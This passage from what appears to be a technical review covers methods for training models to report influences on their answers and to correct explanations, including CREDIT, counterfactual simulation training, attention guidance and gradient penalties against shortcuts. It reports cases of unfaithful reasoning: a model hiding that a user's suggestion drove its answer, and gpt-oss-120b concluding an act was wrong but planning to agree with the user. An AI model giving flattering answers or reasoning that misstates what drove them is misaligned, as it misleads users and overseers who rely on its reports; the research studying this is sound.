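The last two columns are a better test than the overall score. A simple rule, naming the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it, scores between 0.76 and 0.89 overall, about as well as CREDIT in some cases. But that rule can't be used to tell whether the model took its answer from the suggestion or would have given it anyway. CREDIT distinguishes these cases fairly well, though far from perfectly.

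On Qwen3-8B, training on the same lines with shuffled labels gave a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so learning the format was not enough to produce the gain. Explaining the criterion in the prompt gave 0.51. A third method, verbalisation fine-tuning, adds a sentence to the model's reasoning whenever a suggestion was influential. Balanced accuracy in identifying influential suggestions was then 0.74 for the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 for the line shown to users, so developers should train the text that users will read.

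Which tokens the loss covers also matters. Training on the final answer and the last line worked at least as well as training on the whole output (0.88 against 0.86). Training on the last line alone failed because the model left out its final answer in 109 of 120 responses.

Training a model to report one kind of information doesn't automatically teach it to report others. After training on user suggestions alone, Qwen3-8B's score on search results fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to name either a user's suggestion or nothing. Training on all four kinds of information raised that score to 0.84. It also raised the score on question metadata, which was not in the training data, from 0.51 to 0.75. The score on notes in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model, barely rose (0.62 to 0.63).

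CREDIT also corrects the model's report to fit its behaviour. On 500 further questions, wrong suggestions turned 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers into wrong ones before training and 18% after. Zhou and colleagues say that the method reveals influence without reducing it. The loss has no separate regulariser, but its targets include the model's own original answers, which probably has a similar effect. Training can still change the behaviour, as it did for the DeepSeek model, where the same figure fell from 51% to 40%.

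Qwen3-8B with CREDIT was wrong in 339 of 2,121 cases (16%) across user suggestions and five other kinds of information. In a sample of 50 cases where the information influenced the answer but the model failed to name the source, it presented the borrowed answer as its own knowledge in 32. When the reasoning contained a draft of the last line, the draft and the final line disagreed 26% of the time after training, compared with 2% before. Users may take "none" as proof that an answer is independent, so for important decisions it is safer to remove the information and ask again.

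### Rewriting and rewarding the reasoning

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) applies the same kind of test to a model's reasoning. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to mention the cue's influence and trains on the rewritten version. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model detected 87% of influenced answers after this training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%.

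In one example, training corrected the model's explanation but not its behaviour. A user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last donut and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answers "no", with reasoning that presents the matter as minor. After training, it still answers "no", but its reasoning now contains a conclusion that the act was wrong, followed by a plan to adjust the answer to the user's view.

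A higher prediction score doesn't always mean that a model's reasoning has become more informative. Hase and Potts also tested more general changes to the question, such as replacing "most" with "least". On two of four datasets, the second model's predictions improved because the first model's answers had become more consistent. They found this by checking how well the second model could predict those answers without reading the reasoning.

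Cheah and colleagues use reinforcement learning to reward a model for mentioning an inserted word or phrase in its explanation when the insertion changed its answer, and for leaving it out when it did not. Ordinary training on labelled examples had taught models to predict which insertions changed their answers, but not to mention them when explaining a decision. With the reward, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664.

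A model can earn this reward by mentioning the insertions that change its answers, or by no longer changing its answers in response to insertions and mentioning nothing. The second would be a correction to the model's behaviour, and we can't tell from the reward alone which has happened. More generally, training a model's written reasoning to pass a check can produce text that passes without being more truthful.

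### Corrections to the reasoning itself

Other methods change the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, trained Qwen3-32B to follow instructions about how it reasons, such as to reason in Chinese. An editor (a script or another language model) finds the first place where the reasoning breaks the instruction and replaces a few tokens. The model continues from there, and these steps repeat until the reasoning complies. The correction loss covers only the replaced tokens, on average fewer than two per edit, and a KL term keeps the model's predictions on the rest of the text close to the original model's.

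Applying the loss only where a correction was made raised compliance from 13% to 87% with a fixed set of edits, and to 97% when the editor kept correcting the model's newest mistakes. Training on every token of the same edited texts reached only 40.3%. These results are a good argument for limiting the loss in this way when training on corrections to written reasoning.

Without the reasoning instructions, the model's accuracy on the same problems was 96% before training and 95% after. This shows that training left the model's other skills mostly intact, but it doesn't show that the model's answers depend on the corrected reasoning. To make the behaviour fit the explanation, a method must also train that dependence. FRODO, an earlier method that Cheah and colleagues describe, does this with a loss that makes the answer depend on the written rationale.

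People write few of the corrections in this recent work. In *Audited Reasoning Refinement* (2025), a language model compares reasoning with a known correct version, deletes false claims and adds what is missing. In *Deep Interaction* (2026), users edit a model's reasoning themselves, and the program highlights their changes so that the model can revise its response. Training on complete solutions written by people is more common, but the results are mixed. It helped with medical diagnosis. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), however, a model trained on human solutions that a language model had edited only matched a baseline that did no extended reasoning.

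A developer who wants a model to resist wrong suggestions, and to report the ones it still follows, needs to correct both its behaviour and its reports. Counterexamples can correct the behaviour by presenting the same question with no suggestion, with a right one and with a wrong one, always paired with the correct answer. The labels for the reports should then come from the retrained model. The results of Guo and colleagues suggest that both kinds of training could run together, provided the regulariser leaves out the prompts whose answers need to change. They didn't test this combination, and none of the extra data they mixed in was meant to make the model less deferential.

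## When the explanation improves but the model's evidence stays the same

Training can change what a language model writes about its answer without changing the answer. It can also change an attribution without changing what the prediction depends on, even though a program computes the attribution from the network itself. Many attributions cover only part of the computation between input and output, so a network can satisfy the explanation loss by changing that part alone. The heatmap then looks right, but removing the shortcut still changes the prediction as much as before.

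### A copied value

An invented film-review classifier shows how this can happen. Each input is a word and a tag for the website that published the review. The word's value $r$ is 1 for "dull" and 0 for "great". The tag's value $s$ is 1 for the first website and 0 for the second. In the training data, all the negative reviews come from the first website and $r$ always equals $s$, so the tag is a shortcut.

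The network has two layers. The first layer computes a weighted average of $r$ and $s$ at each of two positions. The top layer takes a weighted average of the two positions, which is the score for "negative". After ordinary training, the model relies on the tag alone. An annotator then highlights the word, and the developer trains the top-layer attention to match the highlight. Each pair of weights in the table lists the word's weight first and the tag's second.

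| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights at the word's position | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Top-layer attention | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Explanation loss (mean absolute error) | 1 | 0 |
| Score for "dull" with the tag at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score for "dull" with the tag at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score for "great" with the tag at 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first layer now copies the tag's value into the word's position. The top layer puts all its attention on that position, so the explanation matches the highlight exactly. But the score still changes one for one with the tag and doesn't depend on the word.

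A properly corrected model would leave the word's own value in its position and attend to that. Because $r$ and $s$ are equal on the training data, this model would have the same prediction loss there as the model that copies the tag. Both would also have an explanation loss of zero, so the objective does not favour the corrected model.

Real transformers don't need to learn the copying from scratch. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) points out that information from different words mixes more with each layer. Training may therefore only have to move the top layer's attention to a position that already contains some information about the tag.

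### Local and global attributions

Ferreira and colleagues call an attribution local if it describes a single layer and global if it covers all or most of the network. Top-layer attention is local, while attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed, is global because it combines the attention matrices of all the layers. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains rollout as a sum over all paths from an input word to an output position, where each path contributes the product of the attention weights along it.

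The invented model has no residual connections, so rollout just multiplies its attention weights. After the correction, the only path with any weight runs from the tag through the word's position to the score. Rollout therefore gives (0, 1), with all the credit going to the tag, while top-layer attention gives the tag none. If the first layer had a residual connection, the word's position would hold $r + s$ and rollout would give (0.5, 0.5), correctly showing that the model uses both the word and the tag.

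The two kinds of attribution also produce different training signals. The tag's rollout score includes the path through the word's position, which contributes the top layer's weight on that position times the first layer's weight from there to the tag. A penalty on the score therefore lowers the first-layer weight, which weakens the copying. In the invented model, a loss on top-layer attention doesn't affect that weight.

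In a real transformer, a loss on top-layer attention does reach the lower layers, because the top layer computes its weights from their outputs. But it only trains them to produce the desired weights at the top. Ferreira and colleagues make the difference explicit by writing rollout at layer $l$ as a function $\rho$ of the neighbouring layers' outputs and of the rollout one layer down, $a_{l-1}$. Its gradient then contains an extra term:

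$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial a_{l-1}} \cdot \frac{\partial a_{l-1}}{\partial \theta}$$

The second factor contains the same kind of term for the layer below, and so on down to the first layer. With top-layer attention, the term is missing.

A global attribution such as rollout can still be misleading, because it includes the attention weights but not the size of the values they multiply. Suppose the word's position gives 0.99 of its attention to the word and 0.01 to the tag, but the first layer multiplies the tag's value by 100. The score is then $0.99r + s$, which depends on the tag as much as before, but rollout gives the tag only 0.01.

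ALTI, which the 2022 paper introduced, accounts for the size of these numbers. The later method DecompX also includes the feed-forward layers between attention layers and, optionally, the final classifier. Both take too much computation to use in training. Input-times-gradient is also global, but it describes only small changes to the input, so its scores can be tiny even when the model is very confident.

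### Guiding attention in sentiment classifiers

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether this happens. They trained a language model, BigBird-RoBERTa, on 6,920 short film reviews in which a heuristic had marked the words that justify each label. They applied the explanation loss to top-layer attention, attention rollout or input-times-gradient. Each main result is an average over 15 training runs.

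They then compared six attributions with the highlighted words. The table gives the AUC on validation reviews, the chance that a random highlighted word scores above a random unhighlighted one. Guessing gives 50. The guided attribution is in bold, and "bound" marks runs in which a constraint forced the explanation loss close to its minimum.

| Training | Attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with classifier |
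|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Attention | **78.6** | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | **28.7** | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | **53.8** | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |
| Attention, bound | **87.6** | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Rollout, bound | 63.2 | **89.1** | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
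| Input × gradient, bound | 63.9 | 42.9 | **81.5** | 74.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 |

Guiding attention raised its agreement with the highlights from 35.6 to 78.6, but DecompX's agreement barely changed. In a layer-by-layer comparison, only the top layer's attributions had changed. The unguided attributions also resembled an ordinary model's about as closely as two ordinary models' attributions resemble each other. We would expect this if the model had changed its top-layer attention but still relied on the same evidence.

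ALTI is a partial exception. Its rise from 59.0 to 64.5 is about twice the usual variation between runs, so it is probably real. But it may not reflect a change in the evidence the model uses, because ALTI's calculation directly uses the top layer's attention weights. When the researchers trained on the attention loss alone, with no prediction loss, ALTI rose to 78.2 while DecompX fell to 53.0.

Without guidance, the model's attention had an AUC of 35.6, which means it tended to rank highlighted words below the others. DecompX ranked them somewhat above the others in the same model. An annotator who saw only the attention would have objected to a fault that was at least partly in the explanation method.

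Guiding the two global attributions had little effect, even on the guided attribution, because choosing λ by cross-entropy favours weights too small to matter. Ferreira and colleagues then tried weights of up to 100, with five runs at each. With a large enough weight, the rollout loss reached its minimum, but the cross-entropy rose more than when they guided attention.

### What it costs to change the evidence

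When the explanation loss had to stay low, guiding rollout changed all the other attributions too. DecompX rose from 57.5 to 81.3, and the change appeared throughout the network, not only at the top. Guiding input-times-gradient raised DecompX less, to 64.8. Guiding attention under a similar bound still did not change DecompX.

The next table gives the same models' macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the two classes) on short reviews like the training data and on four other collections.

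| Training | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Rollout | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Input × gradient | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |
| Attention, bound | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout, bound | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
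| Input × gradient, bound | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

The constrained rollout models, which changed their evidence most, lost 3.3 points on short reviews and 1.5 to 2.5 points elsewhere. With input-times-gradient, the average on long film reviews fell to 75.8, and results varied widely between runs. The constrained attention models maintained their performance on short reviews but still used the same words.

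Attention guidance without a bound improved results on long film reviews by 2.1 points. That is less than two standard errors, and most of the gain came from fewer very poor runs. DecompX scores hardly changed, so greater reliance on the highlighted words is unlikely to explain the improvement.

These results also weaken the case for absolute error on input-times-gradient, which looked like a sensible default in experiments by Joshi and colleagues. They reported a gain of almost six points on long film reviews from three runs. Ferreira and colleagues used the same loss and found a gain of 0.1 points over 15 runs.

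They conclude that researchers have overstated the link between this kind of training and reliance on plausible words. The evidence for this is convincing for top-layer attention. It is less clear that changing which evidence a model uses has to reduce accuracy. The film reviews had no known shortcut, so there may have been little to correct. The rollout target also gave equal weight to every highlighted word and none to the rest. An unhighlighted "but" can matter, so part of the lost performance may come from forcing the model to ignore useful words. On Decoy MNIST, where the marked region is irrelevant, the gradient penalty raised test accuracy by 20 points.

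The study is also limited because it infers reliance from unguided attributions instead of deleting words from the guided models' inputs. The researchers checked the attributions on ordinary models by keeping or removing the top-scoring words, and DecompX and ALTI did best. They assumed this would still hold after guidance. They tested only one pretrained model and one task.

### Choosing a model by its explanations

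Runs with the same settings differ so much on new kinds of text that a developer would like to know in advance which run to keep. Better agreement with human highlights seems a reasonable criterion, and Ferreira and colleagues tested it.

They plotted each run's macro F1 on long film reviews against two measures from the validation data, its macro F1 and the agreement between its DecompX attributions and the highlights. Neither predicted macro F1 on the long reviews. They then measured agreement on the long film reviews and 50 Yelp reviews that they had annotated with help from a language model. This didn't predict performance on those texts either.

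Agreement with the highlights on the training domain may not carry over to other text. With constrained attention guidance, attention's agreement rose to 87.6 on short reviews but was 68.8 on long film reviews, slightly below the 70.0 of unguided models. With constrained rollout guidance, DecompX's agreement rose about 24 points on short reviews but only about 8 on the Yelp reviews. A developer who inspects heatmaps on text from the training domain could easily overestimate how well the correction generalizes.

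### Guided explanations that users see

Attention guidance is still used, for example in Eilertsen and colleagues' hate-speech classifier. It guides a single attention head and shows users that head's weights as the explanation. Guidance increased the weights' overlap with human highlights fourfold, but removing the highlighted words affected predictions slightly less than before.

Two other results from the sentiment experiments fit this pattern. The choice of head made little difference in the upper half of the network. It probably would have mattered more if matching the highlights required the model to use different evidence. The overlap score also depends on a cut-off between highlighted and unhighlighted words. On a measure that considers every possible cut-off, the guided head did slightly worse than ordinary BERT's attention (0.753 against 0.778). Some of the fourfold improvement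 may therefore come from where the weights fall relative to the cut-off, not from a better ranking of the words.

Even a network that explains itself by design can have this problem. Some networks contain a selector, which chooses the important features for each example, and a predictor, which receives only those features. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes how training the two together can make the explanations misleading. Suppose a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. The selector can hide the temperature on every warm day by replacing it with 0, and the predictor can learn that 0 means warm. The predictions are correct, but on warm days the explanation omits temperature, the only feature that matters. The paper proposes replacing a hidden feature with a random value from that feature's own distribution, which is much harder for the predictor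 to recognise as a replacement.

### Wrong-reason scores

In image classifiers, the six-method comparison by Friedrich and colleagues measured how far a correction to one explanation carries over to others. Their wrong-reason score, the share of the shortcut that an explanation highlights, is

$$\text{WR} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,[\tilde{e}_i > \alpha]}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 for pixels in the shortcut. The program computes $\tilde{e}_i$ by setting negative attributions to zero and rescaling the rest to lie between 0 and 1. The bracket is 1 if $\tilde{e}_i$ exceeds the threshold $\alpha$, which is the average over all attribution maps in the test set.

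In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) added integrated gradients to the comparison. The table shows the Decoy MNIST scores in per cent, with accuracy on the shifted test set in the last column.

| Method | Input gradient | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 23.1 | 41.3 | 38.7 | 59.8 | 78.9 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 | 98.8 |
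| Grad-CAM penalty (RRR-G) | 11.9 | 21.0 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| Influence functions (RBR) | 2.0 | 17.8 | 15.2 | 37.7 | 99.1 |
| Contextual decomposition (CDEP) | 15.0 | 6.8 | 27.8 | 37.9 | 97.1 |
| HINT | 21.9 | 40.3 | 46.8 | 53.8 | 96.6 |
| Counterexamples | 7.3 | 19.0 | 14.7 | 36.9 | 98.9 |

The gradient and Grad-CAM penalties each improve their own type of explanation most. After training with the gradient penalty, neither gradient method highlights the grey squares, but Grad-CAM still highlights 13.3% of their area and LIME 32.1%. In 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues similarly found smaller and less consistent gains for LIME, SHAP and occlusion than for gradient-based explanations.

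The LIME score doesn't show that the model still relies heavily on the squares, because its accuracy is 98.8%, the same as that of a network that never saw them. The mismatch is even clearer with HINT, whose test accuracy rose by almost 18 points although its Grad-CAM score went up instead of down. A model's explanation and its behaviour can therefore each improve without the other.

The score's definition accounts for some of this. If a square's attribution falls from 1 to 0.2 and the threshold is 0.1, the model uses the square much less, but every pixel in it still counts in full. Dropping negative values creates the opposite problem, because a shortcut that counts as evidence against a class scores zero. LIME also samples at random, so some of its 32.1% may be noise, which could be measured by scoring a network trained without the squares.

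The wrong-reason scores are harder to interpret on the skin images, because the test set has no coloured patches and accuracy on it can't show whether the model still relies on them. Friedrich and colleagues take the lower scores as proof that the corrections were useful. But after training with CDEP, the Grad-CAM score fell from 35.2% to 5.4% while the LIME score rose from 63.6% to 67.4%. A developer who saw only one of these scores would think the correction had worked or failed depending on which one it was.

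One response is to penalise several explanations at once. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, combining the gradient and Grad-CAM penalties on Decoy MNIST reduced the scores to 0.0% for input gradients, 2.2% for integrated gradients and 3.1% for Grad-CAM. LIME still scored 29.6%, and accuracy was 98.1%, slightly below that of the gradient penalty alone. On the clothing images, accuracy was 86.9% with the combination and 89.4% with the gradient penalty alone. Combining losses makes it harder for a model to satisfy the penalty on one explanation while the shortcut remains visible in another. But it takes more computation, and an explanation used in the loss is no longer independent evidence that the correction worked.

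### When a correction does carry over

Defenders of explanation losses can point out that the improvements in these results transferred to explanation methods not used in training. On Decoy MNIST, the gradient penalty roughly halved the LIME score, although LIME works in a completely different way. Accuracy on shifted data confirms that the model's behaviour changed too. In the sentiment experiments, constrained rollout guidance improved all five unguided attributions.

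Transfer should be larger when the guided explanation covers more of the computation, since the model then has fewer other ways to use the shortcut. The sentiment experiments support this, because guiding rollout under a bound moved DecompX by 24 points, while guiding attention under a similar bound didn't move it. The visual question-answering experiments with HINT also support it, because a loss on gradients improved accuracy by 7 points, while the same loss on attention had no effect.

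The image results are more mixed. Grad-CAM covers only the end of the network, so its penalty should transfer less than the gradient penalty. It did on the digits, at least for the other gradient-based methods. On the skin images, however, the Grad-CAM penalty reduced the LIME score from 63.6% to 34.7%, while the gradient penalty reduced it only to 58.9%.

A likely reason is that the gradient penalty didn't fully correct input gradients there, even though they were the explanation it targeted, and left a score of 16.6% on them. The rollout loss likewise had no effect on the other attributions until a bound forced it down. An explanation that covers the whole network is therefore not enough if its loss stays high. But with top-layer attention, even a very low loss is weak evidence that the model has stopped using the shortcut.

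## When the correction fails on new inputs or moves reliance to another shortcut

Guiding top-layer attention can leave the evidence a model uses unchanged. A gradient penalty usually changes that evidence, but not always in the way the annotator intended. The model may stop using the shortcut on the training images but still use it on new ones, or it may switch to another shortcut.

### Flat only at the training points

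The gradient penalty measures the slope at each annotated example and nowhere else. Suppose a classifier scores an X-ray as

$$f = x_1 + \cos(2\pi x_2)$$

where $x_1$ is the size of a lung shadow and $x_2$ is the brightness of a hospital tag. The brightness is 0 at one hospital and 0.5 at the other. The slope with respect to the tag is $-2\pi\sin(2\pi x_2)$, which is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero on every training image whatever the penalty weight. Yet the score is 2 points higher at the first hospital, because the cosine is 1 there and −1 at the second. If pneumonia is more common at the first hospital, the model has kept the whole shortcut.

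An image with a brightness of 0.25 would expose the problem, since the squared slope at that brightness is about 39. But the training data contain no such image, and adding masks to more of the existing images would not help.

The gap between the two hospitals depends on how sharply the function can bend. If its slope can change by at most $M$ per unit of brightness, a function that is flat at 0 and at 0.5 can differ by at most $M/16$ between those points. A difference of 2 therefore requires $M$ to be at least 32, and for the cosine it is about 39. If $M$ were 1, the difference would be at most about 0.06. A penalty at the training points therefore controls the function between them only if something else keeps the function smooth.

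### The smoothness theorem

Heo and colleagues make this argument for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. The model has two inputs, and the second is irrelevant. Each input has a length scale $\theta_i$, roughly the distance it must move before the output can change much. The model assumes that outputs at two points $x$ and $x'$ are correlated by

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{(x_1-x'_1)^2}{2\theta_1^2} - \frac{(x_2-x'_2)^2}{2\theta_2^2}\right)$$

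The length scales are uncertain, and $1/\theta_i^2$ has the same average, $r$, for both inputs. A large $r$ allows rough functions, and a small one allows only smooth functions. The model then learns from the labels and from one further fact, that the slope in $x_2$ is zero at every training point. This corresponds to a gradient penalty that training has satisfied perfectly. For a step of size $\delta$ in the irrelevant input, the theorem states that

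$$f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1, x_2) \;\ge\; 2\delta r\,\Theta\left(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\right)$$

where $\Theta$ stands for a quantity that grows in proportion to the expression in brackets. The remaining dependence on the irrelevant input scales with $r$, so the way to shrink it is to allow only smooth functions.

The exact powers are not very reliable because the proof uses an approximation for small steps and the constant hidden in $\Theta$ depends on the data. That constant could be negative, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. The qualitative conclusion is more reliable because it agrees with the simple calculation for the cosine.

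Heo and colleagues argue that deep networks have no separate smoothness setting for each input, so we can't give only the irrelevant input a long length scale, as we could in a Gaussian process. Weight decay, the usual way to smooth a network, smooths the response to the lung along with the response to the tag.

They also prove a result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Suppose the gradients for the irrelevant inputs are zero at every training point. Moving those inputs by $\Delta x$ then changes the output by an amount that they give as

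$$\Theta\left((\lVert\beta\rVert^2 + \lVert w\rVert^2)\,\lVert\Delta x\rVert\right)$$

with $w$ and $\beta$ the weights into and out of the hidden layer. The change arises because units that are off at a training point can switch on as the input moves away from it. However, the proof supports this only as an upper limit. A network could have huge weights on the lung and none on the tag, and moving the tag would then change nothing. Large weights make it possible for the shortcut to survive, but they don't make it certain. For deeper networks the evidence is experimental.

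### What smoothing costs

In the simplest experiment, Heo and colleagues trained a three-layer network on points in a plane, where only the horizontal position should decide the class. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the decision boundary was almost vertical at the training points but curved between them, so a point's height could still change its class. A weight decay of 1 straightened the boundary, but that is thousands of times the coefficient Ross and colleagues used in the original experiments. Training with interval bounds, which cover a range of values for the irrelevant input, gave nearly vertical boundaries without weight decay.

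Smoothing can also narrow the evidence a model uses. On the sugar-beet images, the network trained with the gradient penalty had all its attribution in one small area of the leaf, while networks trained with interval bounds used a wider area. Heo and colleagues think over-smoothing is the likely cause.

They then added noise of increasing strength to the background of the test images. The table gives accuracy on the worse of the two classes.

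| Training | Noise 1 | Noise 10 | Noise 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.5 | 38.1 | 22.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 66.1 | 53.4 | 34.8 |
| Worst-case noise + gradient penalty | 67.2 | 60.6 | 50.8 |

With weak noise, the penalty alone did about as well as the combination. With the strongest noise, the penalty's average accuracy over the two classes was 56.1%, almost the same as ordinary training (55.8%), while the combination reached 67.5%. We would expect this if the penalty's correction works only near the training images, although the test favours a network that has already trained on noisy backgrounds.

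The hyperspectral network of Schramowski and colleagues behaved similarly. After training with a Grad-CAM penalty on the background, it scored 95% on ordinary test images. Its score fell to 87% when they replaced the background with its average value, and to 82% when they used the average of the whole image instead. The uncorrected network scored 81% and 50% on the same two tests, so the correction helped a great deal, but the background still affected the corrected network's predictions.

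### Reaching beyond the training images

Training on altered inputs addresses the problem directly, because it tests the model at new values of the shortcut. For this approach, Heo and colleagues prove a limit on the remaining dependence:

$$|f(x_1, x_2+\delta) - f(x_1, x_2)| \;\le\; 2\,C\,r\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max}$$

Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance in $x_2$ from any possible input to the training data, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. $C$ is the largest distance in $x_2$ from any possible input to one that the model already handles well. Better training on altered inputs lowers $C$, so the developer can reduce the dependence without making the function smoother. In the X-ray example, that means training on tags of every brightness between 0 and 0.5. The guarantee covers only the values included in the altered inputs, and $C$ is hard to keep small when the irrelevant region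 has thousands of pixels.

Another possible remedy is to penalise an attribution that captures more than the local slope. Integrated gradients from a baseline with the tag at 0 would give the tag a score of −2 at the second hospital, so a penalty on them would detect the shortcut that the input gradient misses. But on the harder Decoy MNIST, where a colour pattern fills half the image, penalising integrated gradients gave only 26.7% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary gradient penalty. Adding worst-case noise raised it to 80.5%. Heo and colleagues did not search widely for good settings, so the low figure may understate what the method can do.

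### Forbidding one cue does not select the right one

Penalizing a model for relying on a skin patch discourages it from using the patch, but does not favour the lesion over any other cue that predicts the label. The find-another-explanation procedure deliberately uses this effect. It bars each new model from the inputs the previous model relied on most, to see what the new model uses instead.

Friedrich and colleagues came across an unplanned case in skin-cancer images. After they penalised input gradients on the coloured patches, a Grad-CAM heatmap highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, which nobody had listed as a shortcut. This is a useful warning, but the evidence comes from inspecting heatmaps. The researchers did not test whether brightening the corners changed the predictions, and the network trained without the penalty may also have used the corners, with the patches drawing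 attention away from them.

Sometimes the inputs contain no better signal for the model to switch to. Schramowski and colleagues also applied their penalty to a network that used ordinary colour photographs of the leaf discs, and no setting they tried made it ignore the background completely. They point out that the corrected hyperspectral network mainly used wavelengths outside the visible range. The colour photographs lack that information, so the leaf was less useful to the second network.

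### Measuring the exchange

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for measuring what happens when a model can use two shortcuts. The model must tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training images. An object pasted beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matches it in 95%. The table shows how many points accuracy falls, relative to images distributed like the training data, when the background, the object or both don't match the car. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups on which the model does worst, and subsampling discards images until the groups are equal in size. Both methods need labels that identify the shortcut.

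| Training | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Subsampling, background labels | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling, object labels | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
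| Subsampling, both labels | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Correcting for one shortcut made the model much worse when the other was misleading. Correcting for both avoided this, but doing so by subsampling cut accuracy on ordinary images from 97.6% to 71.1%. Both cues are misleading in only 0.25% of the training images, so balancing the groups discards nearly all the others. These methods don't use explanations, but masking the background would also leave the object available as a shortcut.

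The evidence from natural photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that classifiers trained on ImageNet associate a watermark with the class "carton", because many carton photographs in the training set have one. Adding a watermark to every test image cut one standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training that network's last layer on images with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on the carton class from a gain of 30 points to 36. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so this difference amounts to three photographs.

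### Why a group can get worse

Li and colleagues describe the exchange as greater reliance on the remaining shortcut. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that accuracy can fall even if that reliance stays the same. In Alavi's linear model, each cue has a strength $s$, and cues that agree with the label count for it while the others count against it:

$$M = s_{\text{right}} + \sum_{\text{agreeing}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j$$

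The sums run over the shortcuts the model still uses, and the prediction is correct when $M$ is positive. Suppose the car's shape has strength 1, the background 2 and the object 1.5. The table gives $M$ for three kinds of image.

| Misleading cue | No correction | Object suppressed | Both suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Background | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Both | −2.5 | −1 | 1 |

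Before the correction, the object helped the car's shape outweigh a misleading background. Suppressing the object removes that support, so the model misclassifies images with a misleading background that it used to get right. The background's strength stays at 2 throughout. In general, suppressing a shortcut $j$ that agrees with the label changes a group's predictions from right to wrong exactly when $0 < M \le s_j$. The lowest value in each column never falls as corrections accumulate, so a developer who tracks only the worst group will miss the damage to the others.

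Alavi tested this on photographs of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each correction was an exact edit that randomised a shortcut in every training image. When an edit removed a helpful cue while a misleading one remained, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% were in the predicted direction. The model wrongly predicted no change for groups whose misleading cues were all suppressed already. Their accuracy fell by 8.5 points, because the shortcuts had led to correct answers on images in which the network could not recognise the animal.

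The effect was much smaller with a pretrained network and real bird photographs. Randomising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4% but lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. The size of this trade-off depends on how well the model can already use the right cue.

The presence of one shortcut in the training data can also reduce a model's reliance on another. *MiMu* (2025), a study of transformers, found that models trained with both a background and a watermark shortcut relied less on the background than models trained with the background shortcut alone. Removing the watermark from such data could therefore increase reliance on the background, an effect that Alavi's linear model does not allow for.

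### Cues that no mask can separate

A colour cast covers the whole photograph, so its mask would be all ones, and penalising every pixel can push the model towards relying on the cast. Suppose an image has two pixels and the cast adds the same amount to both. A model that computes $x_1 - x_2$ detects an edge and ignores the cast, while one that computes $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ responds to the cast alone.

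| Model | Gradients | Penalty with a full mask | Squared effect of the cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 1, −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The mask penalty is four times as large for the edge detector as for the model that uses the shortcut. The last column squares the sum of the gradients, so it measures the slope along the direction in which the cast changes the image. The internal-direction penalty of Dreyer and colleagues uses the same principle, so it could correct for brightness in X-rays when a mask could not.

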